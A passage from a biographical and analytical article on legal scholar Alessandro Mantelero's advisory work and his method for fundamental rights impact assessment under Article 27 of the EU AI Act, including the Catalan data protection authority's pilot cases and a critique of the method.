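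He advised Brazil's Senate on its AI bill, PL 2338. He spoke at a Senate hearing in June 2022, before the bill existed, and returned to Brasília in November 2023 to discuss the Brazilian and EU approaches. In December 2024 the Senate approved a version that requires impact assessments for high-risk systems. The requirement fits his views, but it is weak evidence of his influence because the idea was by then common in proposals for AI laws.

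Since 2022 he has advised the UN Development Programme (UNDP) on teaching human rights impact assessment for AI in Europe and Central Asia, with workshops in Turkey, Georgia and Bosnia and Herzegovina. He led the Ankara workshop on 1 and 2 February 2024. He is also an expert on human rights and AI for INTERPOL, the international police organisation.

His biography lists two other memberships but no work he produced through them. He belongs to the Support Pool of Experts of the European Data Protection Board, the body that brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The pool is a list of outside specialists whom the authorities can call on, so membership does not show that they have consulted him. He is also a member of the OECD's expert group on AI, data and privacy, whose members work on joint texts.

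His biographies list several other organisations that he has advised on data regulation, but give no dates or details. They include the International Labour Organization, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, Italy's communications regulator and one business association, the American Chamber of Commerce in Italy.

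## How does he think AI's impact on rights should be assessed?

Mantelero thinks an organisation should assess an AI system before using it, rate the possible harm to each right separately, and then change the system or its use to reduce the risks. He developed this method in a 2021 article with his Turin colleague Maria Samantha Esposito and in the second chapter of *Beyond Data*. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), he adapted it to the assessment required by Article 27 of the AI Act.

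### What Article 27 requires

The duty applies to public bodies, and to private firms providing public services such as education, healthcare or housing, when they deploy high-risk systems. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. The credit rule does not cover AI for detecting financial fraud, and systems that run critical infrastructure are exempt from the duty.

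Before first using the system, the deployer must describe the purpose, duration and frequency of its use. It must also set out which groups of people are likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how humans will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if that harm occurs. The deployer reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and updates the information when something changes. It may reuse an assessment from a similar case, including one by the provider. If a DPIA already covers part of this, the FRIA only needs to cover the rest.

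Under the original Act, Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the reported start date is now 2 December 2027.

The Act sets no specific fine for ignoring Article 27. Member states choose the penalties and decide how far to fine public bodies, which are among the main deployers the article covers. Mantelero worries that some states will exempt them from fines, as Spain has done under the GDPR. His fallback is Article 35 of the GDPR, under which a data protection authority could demand a DPIA that covers every right at risk and fine an organisation that refuses. This would work only where the system uses personal data, but most systems that make decisions about people do.

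### How he reads the duty

Mantelero disagrees with some people's argument, made while the EU was drafting the Act, that the DPIA made a FRIA unnecessary because Article 35 already mentions risks to people's rights. He says organisations write very little in their DPIAs about rights other than data protection. When they do consider those rights, they tend to reason in data protection terms, which hides how they reached their conclusions about them.

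His most contestable claim is that the Act's idea of acceptable risk cannot apply to fundamental rights. The Act allows some risk to remain in a high-risk system if it is "acceptable", as in the regulation of chemical plants, so a risk could stay high because the benefits of AI seem to justify it. Mantelero's objection is that the Act makes no exception to the protection that the Charter gives fundamental rights. A restriction on a right needs a competing interest that prevails in law, and it must be necessary and proportionate. A city could not lawfully track every driver in real time just because this makes traffic management cheaper.

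This is a fairly orthodox account of the Charter, but it requires more of deployers than the text of Article 27 does. Mantelero in effect uses the Charter to restore Parliament's dropped requirement that deployers give up a system whose risks they cannot reduce. A court might well agree with him, but a local authority that reads only Article 27 won't learn that it may have to abandon its project.

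He also insists that the assessment should begin while the deployer is still planning how to use the system. The article's wording seems to conflict with this, since it asks for measures "in the case of the materialisation of those risks", which sounds like a plan for after the harm. Mantelero argues that a risk materialises as soon as the deployer designs a risky use. On this reading, if a public body plans a chatbot to explain family law, the risk of wrong advice already exists and the body must deal with it. Otherwise, he says, the Act would require a plan for repairing harm but none for preventing it. His aim is sensible, but his reading is strained, because the article's own examples of such measures include complaint procedures, which mostly help people after something has gone wrong.

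His claim that deployers must repeat the assessment has stronger support. Article 27 mentions only updating "information", but Recital 96 refers to updating the impact assessment itself.

### Planning and scoping

In the first phase, the deployer describes the system and considers whether it needs to use AI. Mantelero wants the deployer to ask this again at the end, when it knows the risks and can compare them with those of a procedure without AI. He takes the question partly from the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire for public bodies. It asks whether officials considered a process without automation and what would happen if they did not use the system.

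The deployer then looks at the system and its surroundings. A cancer detection system may work properly and still miss tumours because the hospital's scanner produces poor images. A camera system may be proportionate in an area with a lot of street crime and excessive elsewhere. The deployer identifies the people and rights at stake, reviews the relevant law and court decisions, and lists the safeguards already in place. If there is clearly no risk to anyone, the deployer can stop here.

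All of this depends on information from the provider, and Mantelero thinks the Act handles this badly. It requires providers to give deployers instructions and warn them about known risks, but it does not clearly require providers to share their own assessments of the effects on rights.

### Rating each right

In the second phase, the deployer estimates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right. Likelihood combines the probability of harm with exposure, meaning how much of the group at risk it could reach. Severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to overcome it. Each component has four levels: low, medium, high and very high. Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, a guide for the Catalan data protection authority, define the two ends of each scale like this:

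| Component | Low | Very high |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Harm is unlikely or very unlikely | Harm is very likely |
| Exposure | Few or very few of the people identified | Almost all of them |
| Gravity | Minor harm to the exercise of a right | Serious or even irreversible harm |
| Effort | People can overcome the harm easily, for instance by spending time correcting information | People cannot overcome it, as with lasting illness or death |

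The assessor combines the levels in grids. The first grid has probability on one side and exposure on the other, and the square where they meet gives the likelihood. A second grid gives the severity in the same way, and a third combines likelihood and severity into the overall impact on that right. For example, high probability and very high exposure give a very high likelihood. If the severity is low, the overall impact is medium.

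Mantelero rates impacts in words rather than numbers because nobody can measure discrimination the way they measure temperature, and numbers would make the ratings look more precise than they are. He prefers four levels partly because an even number leaves no middle level for an undecided assessor to choose.

Mantelero measures exposure relative to the group at risk, and he criticises an earlier model, HUDERIA, for using fixed bands for the number of people affected. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, proposed the model for CAHAI, and its lowest band runs up to 10,000 people. He gives the example of a health system that discriminates against people with a rare disease, of whom there are only 5,000. HUDERIA would put this in the lowest band even if the system harmed all of them.

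He does not add the ratings for different rights together, because good data protection cannot make up for discrimination. Organisations can show the ratings side by side on a chart to decide what to fix first. The Canadian tool, by contrast, produces a single score. By Mantelero's count, effects on fundamental rights can contribute at most 20 of the 126 points in its raw impact score. The tool cuts that score by 15% if a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, and he found no evidence to support either percentage.

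Different assessors might not give the same ratings. Phrases such as "may occur" and "significant harm" are open to interpretation, so two competent teams could follow every step and still disagree about gravity. Mantelero relies on experts, who should look at comparable cases and court decisions, record their reasons and state how far they agree. This makes ratings easier to challenge but does not make them consistent. He also wants experts to adapt the grid to each case, which suits the variety of AI systems but makes different organisations' results harder to compare.

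### Reducing the risk

In the third phase, the deployer chooses measures to prevent or reduce the harm, puts them in place and rates the harm to each right again. It repeats this until the remaining risk is acceptable, and keeps monitoring the system once it is in use. A legal requirement or a competing right can justify some of the remaining impact, but Mantelero wants the deployer to consider this only after rating the harm, so that the justification doesn't influence the rating.

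In a footnote to his 2024 article, Mantelero adds that measures count as mitigation only if they make harm less likely. Reducing the severity of harm doesn't count, because the organisation would then be accepting that some harm to people's rights will remain.

### The Catalan test

On 28 January 2025 the Catalan Data Protection Authority, APDCAT, presented the model to the Parliament of Catalonia as the first of its kind in Europe to be applied to specific cases. Mantelero had led the working group that developed it, in which eleven data protection officers took part, according to APDCAT (2025). They tried the method on four systems:

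- a platform that predicts which students will drop out of university
- a tool that estimates how well a company's employees fit its vacancies, including employees who have not applied
- a system for cancer treatment based on medical images
- a voice assistant for older people.

The student platform is the first case in the guide. It estimates the risk that a student will leave, using records from earlier students and data from the student's school, enrolment form and results. The original plan was to show this risk as a green, yellow or red label on dashboards for different users. During the assessment, the team decided that only tutors should see individual predictions. Teachers would get figures for the whole class, so that they did not unconsciously stigmatise weaker students. Students would not see their own label because it might cause anxiety.

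The team rated four rights before and after these and other measures, which included regular checks for bias and a rule that the system should only support human decisions:

| Right | Likelihood | Severity | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Medium, then medium | Medium, then low | Medium, then low |
| Private and family life | Very high, then high | Low, then low | Medium, then medium |
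| Data protection | High, then medium | Medium, then medium | Medium, then medium |
| Non-discrimination | High, then medium | Medium, then medium | Medium, then medium |

The team was concerned about dignity because the model left out facts that could explain a student's results, such as a request for adjustments to teaching, and so might misjudge the student. They rated the probability of this as high but the exposure as low, since it was relevant to few people, which gave a medium likelihood. For non-discrimination, they rated the probability as medium and the exposure as very high, since any bias in the old records could affect every student, which gave a high likelihood.

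The measures clearly changed the design, but three of the four overall ratings stayed at medium. In each of these three, the likelihood fell by one level, but the final grid was too coarse to show it. Only the overall rating for dignity improved, because the severity fell, a kind of reduction that Mantelero rules out in a footnote.

Mantelero and colleagues accept the remaining effect on privacy and data protection because the platform benefits the right to education. That reasoning does not cover the medium risk of discrimination, which they do not justify separately.

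Some of the team's reasons are also weak. It rated the effort needed to overcome a loss of privacy as low because university staff have a duty to protect students' rights and should receive training. These are reasons to expect fewer breaches, but they don't show how easily a student could recover from one. However, the guide presents the cases as the participants wrote them, not as models of good practice, and the participants said that rating the remaining risk was one of the hardest parts.

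According to the guide, people with the right experience can finish a first round in two or three meetings of three hours each. DigiMed's *FRIA model* (2025) concludes that a well-designed FRIA does not put an excessive burden on organisations. But the participants had Mantelero's help, and a small town without a specialist would probably need longer.

The project also did not test whether different teams would rate the same system consistently. Each organisation analysed its own case, discussed it with a FRIA expert and then with the whole group, and revised its analysis. The discussion probably improved the analysis, but a test of consistency would need several teams to rate the same system without talking to each other.

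### The people affected

Mantelero calls participation the "underdeveloped" part of the FRIA and regrets that the EU left it optional. He points out that it is hard to say who could represent a group that exists only because an algorithm created it. For ways to involve people, he refers readers to a 2023 framework by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and SocietyInside.

His template includes questions about whom to involve, but all four rounds of discussion in the Catalan project were among experts. In the student case, the team named students as the main group affected and said families and teachers should take part too, but recorded no consultation with any of them. Students might have had strong views on whether a university should calculate their risk of dropping out without telling them the result.

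*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, is stricter and says that an assessment must involve the affected groups and that deployers must document it openly. One of its examples of harm is SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that a court stopped in 2020. People in the neighbourhoods where the authorities used SyRI could have described how being under suspicion affected them, which an expert might easily underestimate. Mantelero agrees that participation improves an assessment, but his method can be used without it, and an organisation in a hurry will probably leave it out.

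### Questionnaires and automation

Article 27 requires the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees much of the Act, to produce a questionnaire for deployers, "including through an automated tool". Mantelero thinks a questionnaire can help gather facts in the first phase. He objects to making it the whole assessment, because fixed questions cannot anticipate every context and someone still has to judge how serious the harm is. He thinks automation would be worse, since it requires uniform answers. He has similar doubts about formal technical standards and would prefer guidance from regulators, as with the DPIA.

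There is still a good practical case for automation. Much of the information in a FRIA is already in the organisation's DPIA, and Article 27 allows the two to overlap. Software could carry this information across, point out gaps and remind the deployer to update its answers. It could also help bodies that cannot afford an expert and might otherwise copy someone else's assessment. These uses are compatible with most of what Mantelero says. The disagreement is over whether software should also suggest the ratings. His caution there seems right, because a tired official will be tempted to accept whatever it suggests.

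His own template can also lead to box-ticking. It begins with a questionnaire, and in the student case the team answered "not applicable" to several questions. One was about the most important legal decisions on the rights involved, which matters because the method relies on case law to judge gravity. The participants themselves warned against using checklists for fundamental rights.

### Use by regulators and researchers

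APDCAT says in its entry on the Global Privacy Assembly's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025) that the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities have adopted the model. It has also named Brazil as an adopter. APDCAT has presented the model to the Ibero-American Data Protection Network and at a workshop held by Gibraltar's regulator, though presentations are weaker evidence than use.

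The evidence is best for Croatia, where the data protection authority, AZOP, has made the guide available in Croatian. In the programme for its *AI workshop* (2025), AZOP invited participants to bring AI systems they were using or planning. The group was to assess two or three of them with the template.

Adoption does not show that the method protects people better. The Catalan cases record design changes and the effects participants expected from them. They do not measure, for example, whether fewer students dropped out or whether the platform treated some groups worse than others. Finding that out would require following the systems after launch, ideally alongside similar ones that had not gone through a FRIA.

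In May 2026 the Commission's research department published *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*. Mantelero drafted it at the department's request, with support from the Commission official Mihalis Kritikos. It is for researchers seeking EU funds and the experts who review the ethics of their projects. It contains a questionnaire for each group, guidance on rating risks, a long annex of possible effects on rights and a worked case. According to a notice at the front, it is not official EU guidance and creates no new obligations. It could still influence many projects outside Article 27, because applicants have a good reason to follow advice that their reviewers are also reading.

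Besides the 2026 commentary on the AI Act, Mantelero co-edited another that came out in 2025.
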